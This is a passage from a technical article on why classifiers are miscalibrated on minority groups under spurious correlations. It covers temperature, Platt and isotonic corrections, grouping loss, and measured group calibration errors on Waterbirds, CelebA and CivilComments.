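|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 98.4% | +98.4 |
| 90% | 37.0% | 82.2% | +45.2 |
| 95% | 65.1% | 85.7% | +20.6 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 95.6% | +3.1 |

The classifier in every row is perfectly calibrated on the training distribution. Even when the bird alone would allow 95% accuracy, the gap on waterbirds on land is about 21 points. So moderately good evidence from the bird and a strong correlation between bird type and background are enough to produce a large gap, even if the network uses the bird and makes no mistake in turning its evidence into probabilities.

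The table also shows that better evidence from the bird quickly shrinks the gap, which is nearly gone at 99%. The other way to shrink it is to change the first term of the equation, as training on reweighted groups does.

### Learning the exceptions from few examples

So far we have assumed that the classifier's predictions are based on the exact frequencies. A real network has to estimate everything from its training examples, and its errors differ from those of the background-only predictor, which misclassifies all 240 minority images in the training set. The ERM classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence got all of those images right, but still misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group.

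In the synthetic example by Idrissi and colleagues, the model uses noise features to memorise the training examples that break the spurious correlation. When there are more noise features than training examples, some combination of the noise features will happen to match the labels, and the model can use it to correct the logit of one example while hardly affecting the rest. In their plot of the predicted probability, the memorised examples appear as small islands where the prediction is the opposite of what the spurious feature indicates. A new minority example falls outside these islands, so the model gets it wrong, often with high confidence.

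Once this has happened, the training set no longer shows the problem. Le and colleagues point out that methods that find minority examples by looking for training errors fail when training accuracy nears 100%, because too few errors are left. Checking calibration on the training set would fail for the same reason.

Perfect training accuracy also inflates confidence. If every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, multiplying the last layer's weights by a number above 1 reduces the loss on all of them. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep growing without regularisation or early stopping. Larger weights also enlarge the logits of misclassified test examples. In the limit, every confidence is 100% and each group's signed gap equals its error rate. For the classifier above, the limit is 40.0 points on the worst group and 2.7 points on average, so larger logits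 cause far more overconfidence on the minority, where the classifier makes more errors.

Under the normal model in the previous section, a classifier that is calibrated on the training distribution and 60% accurate on waterbirds on land would have a gap of about 25 points between its confidence and accuracy. If a real network with that accuracy has a gap close to the 40-point limit, some of the excess probably comes from overfitting. This comparison is rough because nobody has shown that the evidence that networks extract from birds is normally distributed.

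Limited data can make a model overconfident even when the model is too small to memorise its training set. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) study logistic regression under favourable conditions. The inputs are standard normal, the labels follow a logistic model, and there are many more examples ($n$) than input dimensions ($d$). They prove that when $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, unregularised logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%. When $d/n$ is small, the gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to $d/n$.

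The reason is that the fitted weights point partly in the wrong direction. Let $w_*$ be the true weights, $\hat w$ the fitted ones, $\theta$ the angle between them and $Z$ a standard normal variable. When the model reports a probability $p$, the true probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_*\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\lVert w_*\rVert Z\right)\right]$$

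where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The factor $\cos\theta$ shrinks the evidence because part of the reported score comes from irrelevant directions, and the term with $Z$ adds variation that the model doesn't know about. Both pull the true probability towards 50%.

This theorem covers a single population with no minority groups. It suggests that anything a network must learn from only 56 images will be poorly estimated, but it doesn't quantify the resulting gap. The result also depends on the logistic curve, since Bai and colleagues construct another curve for which the fitted model is underconfident at some levels.

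### A theory of rare classes

The closest theory to the minority-group problem is about rare classes. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, ask why overfitting hurts the rarer of two classes more. In their model, the rare class has label $y=+1$ and probability $\pi$, the common class has label $y=-1$, and the inputs in each class are normal with mean $y\mu$ and identity covariance. They study the linear classifier that separates the training data with the largest margin. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same direction when the data are separable.

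The margin here is the logit multiplied by the label. Lyu and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow with $n/d$ fixed. Below a critical value of $n/d$ the training data are almost surely separable, and the margins approach these distributions:

$$\text{test: } \rho\lVert\mu\rVert + y\beta_0 + G \qquad\quad \text{training: } \max\{\kappa,\ \rho\lVert\mu\rVert + y\beta_0 + G\}$$

Here $G$ is standard normal, $\rho$ measures how well the classifier's direction agrees with $\mu$, $\beta_0$ is the intercept, and $\kappa$ is the smallest margin on the training set. The two distributions differ only in that overfitting has pushed every training margin that would have been below $\kappa$ up to exactly $\kappa$.

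The intercept is negative, so the rare class lies closer to the boundary and more of its examples need this push. With $\rho\lVert\mu\rVert = 1.5$, $\beta_0 = -1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the rare class makes up about 2% of examples. Training pushes up the margins of half the rare class, compared with 2.3% of the common class. Training error is zero on both classes, but test error is 31% on the rare class and 0.6% on the common one.

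The classifier favours the common class because it has a limited capacity to push training logits away from where they would otherwise fall, and the limit applies to the average squared push over all examples. Large pushes for a few examples hardly affect this average, so setting the boundary in favour of the common class and fitting the rare examples individually uses little of this capacity.

Lyu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on imbalanced samples from three real datasets of gene-expression data, CIFAR-10 images and IMDb film reviews, and found the same truncated shape in the logits each time. For the images and reviews, the classifier's inputs were features from pretrained networks. The assumption of normal inputs may therefore matter less than expected, at least for the shape of the logits.

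In their simulations, calibration error grows as the rare class gets rarer, but they first move the boundary so that both classes have the same error rate. This sets the intercept to zero and gives the rare class too much probability. With $\pi = 0.1$, for instance, a calibrated classifier would subtract 2.2 from the log-odds to account for the class frequencies, and the rebalanced one does not. The simulations are therefore poor evidence that classifiers are overconfident when they mistake a rare class for a common one. The difference between training and test logits is stronger evidence for that.

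Part of this carries over directly to rare groups. If a linear last layer separates the training data, every training example in every group has a margin of at least $\kappa$, even if the classifier does poorly on new examples from that group. The explanation based on capacity is also plausible, since raising the logits of 56 images uses little of it. One could even treat the land images as a separate two-class problem, in which waterbirds are a rare class making up 1.6% of the images.

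The error-rate formulas don't apply here. A network trains on both backgrounds, so it can learn what waterbirds look like from the 1,057 on water as well as the 56 on land. The model of Lyu and colleagues has no spurious feature, and it takes the features as given, whereas a deep network learns them. They leave both extensions to future work. Experiments are needed to determine whether a larger network memorises more of the exceptions or learns better features for them.

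### When calibration rules out the shortcut

A classifier can be calibrated on one distribution while relying entirely on a spurious feature, as the background-only predictor does. Calibration on several distributions is a much stronger requirement. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier that assigns some patients in two hospitals a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the classifier may be relying on something whose relation to illness differs between the hospitals.

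They call each source of data an environment and require a classifier $f$ to be calibrated within each one, much as multicalibration does for groups. For every environment $e$ and every probability $\alpha$ that $f$ outputs there,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha,\ E = e] = \alpha$$

Calibration in several environments at once is demanding. Suppose a digit's shape points to the wrong class 25% of the time in each of two environments, while its colour is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The classes are equally common, and the two cues err independently. When shape and colour agree, they are right 96.4% of the time in the first environment and 92.3% in the second, so no single probability for that combination is calibrated in both. A classifier that ignores colour can give the class indicated by shape a probability of 75% and be calibrated in both. In a similar setting,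 Wald and colleagues find that the only classifiers calibrated in both environments are the best one that ignores colour and the trivial one that always gives the same probability.

Their main theorem covers continuous features. It assumes that the label has the same base rate in every environment. Some features are normally distributed within each class, with the same distributions in every environment. The other $d_{sp}$ features, the spurious ones, are also normal within each class, but their covariance $\Sigma_i$ and the distance between their class means $\mu_i$ vary with the environment $i$. The classifier is linear, with an invertible function such as the sigmoid applied to its score. Under these assumptions, if the classifier is calibrated on more than $2d_{sp}$ environments in general position, its weights on all the spurious features are zero, so it is calibrated in every other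 environment of this type.

General position means that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $(\Sigma_i x + \mu_i,\ 1)$ span $d_{sp}+1$ dimensions. This condition rules out coincidences between environments, and the sets of environments that fail it have measure zero.

The proof uses the fact that if a classifier's score is normally distributed in each class, with means a distance $m$ apart and the same variance $v$, the true log-odds rise by $m/v$ for each unit of score. A given score can correspond to the same probability in every environment only if $m/v$ is the same in all of them. Each environment therefore adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, and with enough different environments, all the equations hold only if the spurious weights are zero.

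In an invented example, a classifier uses one stable feature, whose class means are 1 apart with variance 1, and one spurious feature. The classes are equally common, and the classifier applies the sigmoid to the spurious feature plus half the stable feature. It is calibrated wherever $m/v = 1$.

| Environment | Spurious feature: distance between means | Spurious feature: variance | Score: $m$ | Score: $v$ | $m/v$ |
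|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.4 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated in A and B, although the spurious feature is useless in B. In C, where the correlation is reversed, the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right only 29% of the time. So checking calibration in two environments is not enough here, even with a single spurious feature. The theorem requires at least three, and this classifier would be miscalibrated in a third environment unless that environment's mean distance and variance lay on a straight line with those of A and B.

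The required number of environments is hard to reach in practice. An image background may correspond to hundreds of features inside a network, and few datasets come from twice that many sources. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so that calibration is exact. It doesn't show that an approximately calibrated classifier relies only a little on spurious features. Wald and colleagues regard the theorem as motivation rather than full justification for using calibration this way.

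Their experiments, on models from 2021 and earlier, partly support the idea. Across 300 models trained on coloured digits, average ECE over the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on test data where the colour correlation was reversed. On CivilComments, a training penalty for miscalibration in each demographic environment raised the ERM model's group accuracy from 63.7% to 80.4%. But most of this gain did not require the environments. Recalibrating the finished model on pooled data raised accuracy to 77.0%, and that step can move the decision threshold but cannot change which features the model uses. On satellite images from different regions, pooled recalibration raised accuracy in the worst region only from 32.6% to 33.1%, while the penalty raised it to 44.2%.

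For Waterbirds, the result depends on what counts as an environment. Making land and water the two environments, the obvious choice, fails because the background-only predictor reports the correct frequency of waterbirds for each background and is therefore calibrated in both. The theorem doesn't apply to this split because the base rate of waterbirds differs between the two environments.

A more useful choice would be collections of photographs in which the link between bird and background varies but the share of waterbirds stays about the same. The Waterbirds training and test sets come close, with 23.2% and 22.2% waterbirds. Comparing these sets makes the background-only predictor easy to detect, because landbirds appear in 98.4% of the land images in the training set but only 77.8% of those in the test set.

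## What a single temperature can and cannot correct

Overfitting inflates the logits of every group, and dividing all the logits by one number can reverse that. But if a classifier gives two groups the same confidence and is right more often on one of them, no single temperature can calibrate both. Real classifiers probably have both problems, so how much temperature scaling helps a minority group depends on how much of its overconfidence comes from each.

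### Fitting the temperature

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a 1958 test of whether probability forecasts for two outcomes "vary too much" or too little. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it a standard correction for neural networks. On a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, it lowered ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

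To fit the temperature $T$, the practitioner minimises the log loss on held-out examples. Let $z_{ik}$ be the logit of class $k$ for example $i$, let $y_i$ be the true class, and let $\beta = 1/T$. The loss is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\right]$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $\beta$ is the average of the logits $z_{ik}$, weighted by the scaled probabilities $p_{ik}(\beta)$. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero therefore gives

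$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik}(\beta)\, z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is the average logit we would expect if the scaled probabilities were correct. Guo and colleagues derive the same equation differently. Of all the probability assignments for the held-out examples that satisfy it, temperature scaling gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most uncertain.

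The second derivative of the loss is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, so it is never negative. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss has a single minimum as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. This would happen if someone fitted the temperature of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds classifier on its training set, because the classifier was trained to convergence and made no training errors.

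With two classes the equation is simpler. Let $m_i$ be the logit margin, here the predicted class's logit minus the other class's logit, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scaled confidence is $\sigma(m_i/T)$, and the fitted temperature satisfies

$$\sum_{i} m_i\left[\sigma(m_i/T) - a_i\right] = 0$$

The bracket is confidence minus correctness, so the fit sets the margin-weighted sum of these signed gaps to zero. The sum includes held-out examples from every group, so overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. If every margin is the same, a group with 5% of the examples needs an average gap 19 times as large as the gap on the other 95% to balance it. The fit can therefore leave the majority nearly calibrated and the minority poorly calibrated.

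The equation also assumes that the held-out labels are correct. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures to single labels on data where many people had labelled each example. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature that best matched the full spread of human answers was 1.3 to 3.5 times the single-label temperature. CivilComments has majority-vote labels, so a temperature fitted to them may be too low for comments on which people disagree.

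### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit margin of 3 on every prediction, which corresponds to a confidence of 95.3%. It is right on 97% of a majority group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 60% of a minority group that makes up the other 5%. The margin and accuracies are invented, but the group shares are the same as those of birds on matching and misleading backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set.

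Accuracy over both groups is $0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.60$, or 95.15%. Because all the margins are equal, the fitted temperature is the one that makes confidence equal to this accuracy:

$$\frac{3}{T} = \log\frac{0.9515}{0.0485} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx 1.01$$

The table compares this temperature with four others, with signed gaps in percentage points.

| Temperature | Confidence | Gap on all the data | Majority gap | Minority gap |
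|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (calibrates the majority) | 97.0% | +1.9 | 0 | +37.0 |
| 1 (no scaling) | 95.3% | +0.1 | −1.7 | +35.3 |
| 1.01 (fitted to all the data) | 95.2% | 0 | −1.9 | +35.2 |
| 2.32 (fitted to equal shares) | 78.5% | −16.7 | −18.5 | +18.5 |
| 7.40 (calibrates the minority) | 60.0% | −35.2 | −37.0 | 0 |

Fitting the temperature removes almost all of the pooled calibration error, which was already small, but reduces the minority's overconfidence by only a tenth of a point. To calibrate the minority, the temperature would have to rise to 7.4, which would leave the majority underconfident by 37 points and raise the log loss over all the data from 0.19 to 0.53.

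In every row the two gaps differ by 37 points, the difference in accuracy between the groups. The temperature only determines how those 37 points are divided between the groups. The larger gap is therefore always at least 18.5 points, and it is that small only when the classifier is badly underconfident on the data as a whole.

The row for equal shares matters for Waterbirds because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. In this example, a temperature fitted on equal shares would be about 2.3. On a test set with the same balance, the pooled ECE would be zero, even though confidence would be 18.5 points too high in one group and 18.5 points too low in the other. With the same temperature, the classifier would be underconfident by nearly 17 points on data with the training mix. So a published temperature result on Waterbirds is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the mix of groups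 used to fit the temperature.

Temperature scaling cannot calibrate a two-class classifier on a group where its accuracy is below 50%, because even an infinite temperature only lowers confidence to 50%. Sagawa and colleagues reported accuracy below 50% on their worst CelebA group.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so a more flexible correction might do better. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on held-out data and replaces the logit $z$ of the positive class with $az + b$. Isotonic regression fits a step function from the score to a probability, and the only restriction is that a higher score can't get a lower probability.

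Neither correction helps in the example if the errors are split evenly between the two classes. Both use only the score, so they assign the same probability to any two examples with the same score. If the majority group is right 97% of the time at some score and the minority group 60% of the time, the gap between assigned probability and accuracy differs by 37 percentage points between the groups, whatever probability the correction assigns.

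Flexibility helps when the groups have different scores. Suppose the minority's margin is 2 instead of 3, which lowers its confidence to 88.1%, and nothing else changes. Isotonic regression can now calibrate both groups by mapping 88.1% to 60% and 95.3% to 97%. Temperature scaling increases the minority's overconfidence from 28.1 to 29.2 points, because the majority is underconfident and outweighs the minority in the fit, which brings the fitted temperature to about 0.95. Futami and Ishida report one case on CelebA where temperature scaling raised the worst-group ECE from 3.4 to 4.8 points, though the standard deviation over five runs was about one point.

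The intercept $b$ in Platt scaling does not help with the different margins in this example, because it only moves probability from one class to the other. It can also change which class the classifier predicts. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

Changing the objective can't calibrate both groups when they have the same scores but different accuracies. Wald and colleagues propose an isotonic map that minimises the squared error in the worst environment instead of the pooled error. For the two groups with equal margins, this map would set every confidence to 60%. The minority's squared error would then be 0.24, the lowest it can be, and the majority's would be 0.17, so the minority alone determines the result. The majority would be underconfident by 37 points.

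### Grouping loss

Grouping loss is the part of a classifier's error that arises because examples with the same score have different true probabilities. A correction based only on the score cannot remove it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) defines grouping loss for any proper scoring rule, which is a measure of error, such as log loss or squared error, that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

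For squared error it is a variance. Let $A$ be 1 if a prediction is right and 0 otherwise, let $Q = P(A = 1 \mid X)$ be the true probability that it is right given the input, and let $S$ be the confidence. If a correction $\tau$ replaces $S$ with $\tau(S)$, the expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(A \mid X)]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Q \mid S)]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\tau(S) - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid S])^2\right]}_{\text{calibration loss}}$$

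The correction appears only in the last term. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition for language models and gives an example. A model answers every question with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, yet someone who looked at the questions could predict every failure. The confidence can't be used to predict any of them because it is the same for every answer.

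In the two-group example with equal margins, all the data have the same score, so the grouping loss due to the two groups is the variance of their accuracies:

$$0.05 \times 0.95 \times (0.97 - 0.60)^2 \approx 0.0065$$

The calibration loss before any scaling is about 0.000001. Temperature scaling removes that and leaves the 0.0065 untouched. (Perez-Lebel and colleagues sum squared errors over the classes, which doubles the figure to 0.013 when there are two.)

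If the input reveals the group, 0.0065 is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because true probabilities may also vary within each group. If every bird is clear enough to identify with certainty, each $Q$ is 0 or 1, the irreducible term is 0, and the grouping loss is 0.046, the whole squared error after scaling. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the same kind of bound to estimate grouping loss on real data, where nobody knows the true probabilities. They divide inputs with similar scores into regions and measure how much accuracy differs between regions. They also subtract a term for binning, because each bin contains a range of scores, and accuracy would vary within it even without grouping loss.

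Some or all of the 0.0065 may be irreducible if the input does not reveal the group. Label-defined groups can differ in accuracy at the same score even when the classifier outputs the true probability for every input. The grouping loss is then zero, and the classifier cannot learn anything more from the image.

A grouping loss of 0.0065 seems small next to an overconfidence of 35 points because it is an average over all the data, which gives small groups little weight, much as ECE does. If the minority were 1.2% of the data, like the waterbirds on land, the same difference in accuracy would give a grouping loss of only 0.0016.

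Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a similar contrast in Mistral-7B, a small language model. They asked it for people's birth dates and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. Across all the people, confidence was close to accuracy, and the estimated lower bound on grouping loss was 0.002. The calibration curves were satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people.

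### When one correction helps every group

The two-group example is unfavourable to temperature scaling because its groups have equal scores but unequal accuracies. Suppose instead that training has doubled every logit, so that the majority has a margin of 6 and the minority a margin of 2, when the correct margins are 3 and 1.

| Group | Confidence before | Accuracy | Gap before | Gap at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
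| Majority | 99.8% | 95.3% | +4.5 | 0 |
| Minority | 88.1% | 73.1% | +15.0 | 0 |

A temperature of 2 calibrates both groups. Fitting gives this value regardless of each group's share of the data, because each group's term in the equation is zero at that temperature. The minority gains the most. You can fit the temperature on held-out data without group labels, or even on the majority alone.

A single temperature can correct part of the overconfidence in real networks, because training past a perfect fit enlarges the logits in every group. For a classifier that is right on 60% of waterbirds on land, this enlargement pushes the gap between confidence and accuracy towards 40 points, compared with about 25 for a calibrated classifier under the normal model of the previous section. If that model is roughly right, a good temperature could remove up to 15 of the 40 points, but not the other 25.

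Guo and colleagues found evidence that the networks of 2017 were miscalibrated in much the same way across classes. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers came out nearly equal, so the correction amounted to temperature scaling. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". But they did not compare groups within a class. A multiplier for "landbird" applies equally to birds on land and on water, so nearly equal multipliers provide little evidence about whether the backgrounds need different corrections.

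*RegioZH* (2026) tests two language models on regional varieties of Chinese and finds both overconfident. For one model, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered the average ECE from 0.25 to 0.10, which suggests that much of its overconfidence was common to the regions. But ECE didn't fall steadily in every region, and the other model still had an ECE of 0.59 at a temperature of 2. The average also doesn't show how much the worst region improved.

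### Telling shared and group-specific miscalibration apart

We can tell which kind of miscalibration a classifier has by comparing the groups' accuracy at the same confidence. If the miscalibration is shared, the groups are equally accurate at each confidence level and their calibration curves coincide, even if the curves are far from the diagonal. If it is group-specific, the curves separate. In the first example, the groups are right 97% and 60% of the time at 95.3% confidence. No single rescaling of confidence can correct both, because it would give both groups the same new confidence.

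Another check is to fit a temperature to each group separately. When training has doubled every logit, both groups get a temperature of 2. In the first example, the majority gets 0.86 and the minority 7.4. Similar temperatures don't prove that one correction is enough, since each summarizes a whole curve in one number, but very different ones show that a single temperature will leave at least one group badly calibrated.

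These estimates are noisy for small groups. The variance of the logits, which gives the curvature of the log loss, also determines the standard error of $1/T$. With 133 held-out examples, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, the minority's $1/T$ would be $0.14 \pm 0.06$. One standard error either way corresponds to temperatures from about 5 to 13. The estimate is too imprecise for a correction but precise enough to rule out the majority's temperature of 1.16.

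A fitted temperature near 1 does not show that all groups are calibrated. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports a fitted temperature of 1.0 for three toxicity classifiers trained in different ways. The ERM classifier had an overall ECE of 0.013, but its calibration differed between identity groups. A classifier trained on reweighted data had an ECE of 0.042, with the error concentrated in comments that mention particular identities. A single temperature for all comments could not correct either pattern.

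On Waterbirds, these checks work best when they compare all birds on misleading backgrounds with all birds on matching ones. A predictor that uses only the background would pass a comparison of land images with water images, and a group defined by label can fail the check even when every probability is correct.

All of this requires someone to name the groups in advance. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) instead treats miscalibration as varying over the whole input space, so a search can find regions where confidence is wrong without a list of groups. When the groups are known, a practitioner can also give each its own temperature, as *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) proposes. The classifier then needs to know the group of every new example, and for a group defined partly by its label, such as waterbirds on land, that would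 require already knowing the label.

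## Measured gaps on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

The studies that measure and correct calibration by group mostly use groups defined by an attribute, such as all men or all comments that mention Muslims. On such groups in CelebA and CivilComments, ordinary classifiers have a worst-group ECE of roughly 3 to 14 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points over all the data. The highest values come from very small groups and are partly noise. These studies give no calibration figures for waterbirds on land or for blond men. For those groups we have only accuracy, which can only tell us how large the gap could be.

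### Large groups in CelebA and CivilComments

Hansen and colleagues trained three classifiers by ERM, two on CelebA and one on CivilComments. For CelebA, they trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a large image collection. For CivilComments, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The test sets were a fixed fifth of each dataset, about 40,500 photographs and 89,600 comments. They measured ECE with ten equal-width bins and averaged the results over three random splits of the remaining data into training and validation sets.

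Their 18 CelebA groups include men, women, people with glasses and people with wavy hair. The smallest, people with pale skin, has about 1,740 test images. Hansen and colleagues mention that hair colour is hard to predict for some label-dependent groups because of spurious correlations, but none of their 18 groups depends on hair colour. Of the 13 CivilComments groups, eight each contain comments that mention a particular identity, and five each contain comments that do not mention a particular identity. The smallest, comments that mention Black people, has about 1,690 test examples.

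The comparison covers the uncorrected classifiers and several corrections fitted on 20% or 40% of the training data, which was withheld from training. The corrections include temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and HKRR, which uses group membership as well as the score. HKRR finds a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the frequency of the positive class, shifts those scores, and repeats until no large difference remains. The table gives ECEs in percentage points, as overall / worst-group.

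| Correction | DistilBERT, CivilComments | ViT, CelebA | ResNet-50, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 / 6.5 | 1.6 / 6.9 | 0.8 / 2.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.5 / 4.4 | 2.8 / 7.2 | 1.7 / 4.6 |
| Platt scaling | 0.4 / 4.7 | 0.9 / 4.7 | 0.5 / 3.7 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.2 / 3.2 | 0.5 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 5.1 |
| HKRR | 1.3 / 4.7 | 0.8 / 3.1 | 0.6 / 2.4 |

Without correction, the worst-group ECE is three to four times the overall ECE. On CivilComments, isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, reduces the worst-group ECE from 6.5 to 3.2 points and does better than HKRR. Much of DistilBERT's calibration error on its worst group was therefore probably either shared by all the groups or in a range of scores that was more common in this group than in the others.

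The ResNet results show the risk of choosing a correction by its average ECE. Isotonic regression gives the lowest overall ECE of any method, 0.3 points, but also the highest worst-group ECE, 5.1 points. HKRR has twice the overall ECE but less than half the worst-group ECE. On the ViT, HKRR also lowers the worst-group ECE far more than isotonic regression does. One would expect this if the CelebA groups differ in accuracy at the same score.

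Temperature scaling raised the overall ECE of all three classifiers, although the method is meant to lower it. The way Hansen and colleagues chose the temperature may explain this. They tried every value from 0.2 to 4.0 in steps of 0.2, as well as the value that minimises log loss, and kept whichever did best on validation data. For HKRR, "best" meant the lowest worst-group error. If they applied the same rule to the temperature, they may have accepted a higher overall ECE to reduce the worst-group error. The worst group improved only on CivilComments.

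The rows also don't all describe the same underlying classifier. Temperature scaling can't change a predicted class, yet the ResNet's accuracy is 94.5% without it and 93.3% with it. The classifier itself must differ, because some of its training data was used to fit the correction instead. This may also explain part of the rise in worst-group ECE from 2.8 to 4.6 points. Comparing only the four corrected ResNets avoids most of this problem, since their accuracies are all between 93.3% and 93.5%. Among them, HKRR still has the lowest worst-group ECE and isotonic regression the highest. The problem is much smaller for DistilBERT, whose accuracy was 91.5% before temperature scaling and 91.4% after.

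Chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of about 2 points on a group of 1,700 examples, assuming ten evenly filled bins and $p(1-p) = 0.1$, and less if the bins are uneven. The 6.5 and 6.9 points of DistilBERT and the ViT are far above that. The ResNet's 2.8 points may not be, if they come from one of the smallest groups, but the result tables list the maximum without the group it came from. The standard deviations, which range from 0.1 to 1.3 points for the worst-group values above, don't settle the matter because they measure variation between training runs on the same test set and so don't capture chance errors in that set.

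Hansen and colleagues conclude that ordinary training often leaves little group miscalibration to correct. They base this mainly on tabular datasets, such as census and loan records, where HKRR gave no statistically significant improvement over simple neural networks. On images and text, HKRR lowered the worst-group error in five of six combinations of model and dataset, and isotonic regression did so in four, but the improvement was usually less than 5 points.

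### A second study of the same groups

Futami and Ishida used the same collections of groups, but they froze each classifier before correcting it, so their comparisons don't mix the effect of the correction with the effect of less training data. For a ResNet on CelebA, temperature scaling raised the overall ECE from 1.0 to 1.5 points and, as described earlier, the worst-group ECE from 3.4 to 4.8. This is weak evidence on its own because results varied between runs, but it agrees with both CelebA results above. Futami and Ishida suggest that one temperature for all the data may not be enough to correct errors in particular groups.

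Temperature scaling can raise ECE even when the temperature isn't chosen for the worst group. It fits the temperature by minimising log loss, which can disagree with ECE when a single temperature describes the miscalibration poorly. Platt scaling was more dependable in these experiments, especially for overall ECE. The summary chart for the ViT and a BERT text classifier shows only the method that improved each measure most, so it indicates what the best of several corrections can achieve, not what a practitioner should expect from any one of them.

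Their main subject is how to measure and correct calibration when few examples have labels, which matters for rare groups. In one version, the researcher has a sample of positive examples and a sample of unlabelled ones, and knows the overall share $\pi_+$ of positives. Let $c$ be 1 for members of a group and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be 1 for scores in a chosen bin. The calibration error for that group and bin is then

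$$\mathbb{E}[c\,w\,(Y - f)] = \pi_+\,\mathbb{E}[c\,w \mid Y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[c\,w\,f]$$

The first term on the right needs only positive examples, and the second needs no labels.

In CelebA, 14.8% of the photographs show blond people. Suppose that 1.2% of these blond photographs show men with scores between 30% and 40%, and that 0.4% of all photographs show men with scores in this range. Blond men in the range then make up 0.148 × 1.2%, or 0.18%, of all photographs. About 44% of the men in the range are therefore blond, so their scores are too low.

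On tabular datasets, calibration estimates made without full labels mostly agreed with estimates from full labels. On CelebA and CivilComments, corrections fitted without full labels still reduced both overall ECE and multicalibration error. Classifiers that were themselves trained on incomplete labels tended to be worse calibrated before correction. Measurement is simpler for blond men when the group is defined by the label. Every member then has the same label, so a sample of their photographs is enough to compute accuracy, mean confidence and the signed gap.

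### Eight small identity groups

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, a preprint by Mokshit Surana, reports the largest group calibration errors on CivilComments. Surana drew 200,000 comments from a 1.8-million-comment version of the dataset, fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 of them and tested it on 20,000. The ERM classifier had an error rate of 5.35% and an overall ECE of 1.3 points, measured with 15 bins of equal width. Its ECE was 1.0 point on the 18,217 test comments that mention no identity, but ranged from 3.9 to 14.4 points on eight identity groups.

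The table compares these values with the noise floor, again in percentage points. The floor depends on each group's error rate, which Surana gives as a difference from the background rate. The background rate is about 4.5%, judging from the overall rate. One floor column assumes that the comments fill eight bins evenly, the most that an ECE based on confidence can use here. The other assumes that they fill all 15 evenly, which is possible for an ECE based on the probability of toxicity.

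| Identity mentioned | Comments | ECE | Floor, 8 bins | Floor, 15 bins | ECE minus background ECE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 566 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 (2.6 to 6.0) |
| Male | 506 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 (3.0 to 6.6) |
| Christian | 474 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 (2.5 to 6.0) |
| White | 276 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 7.7 (6.4 to 14.4) |
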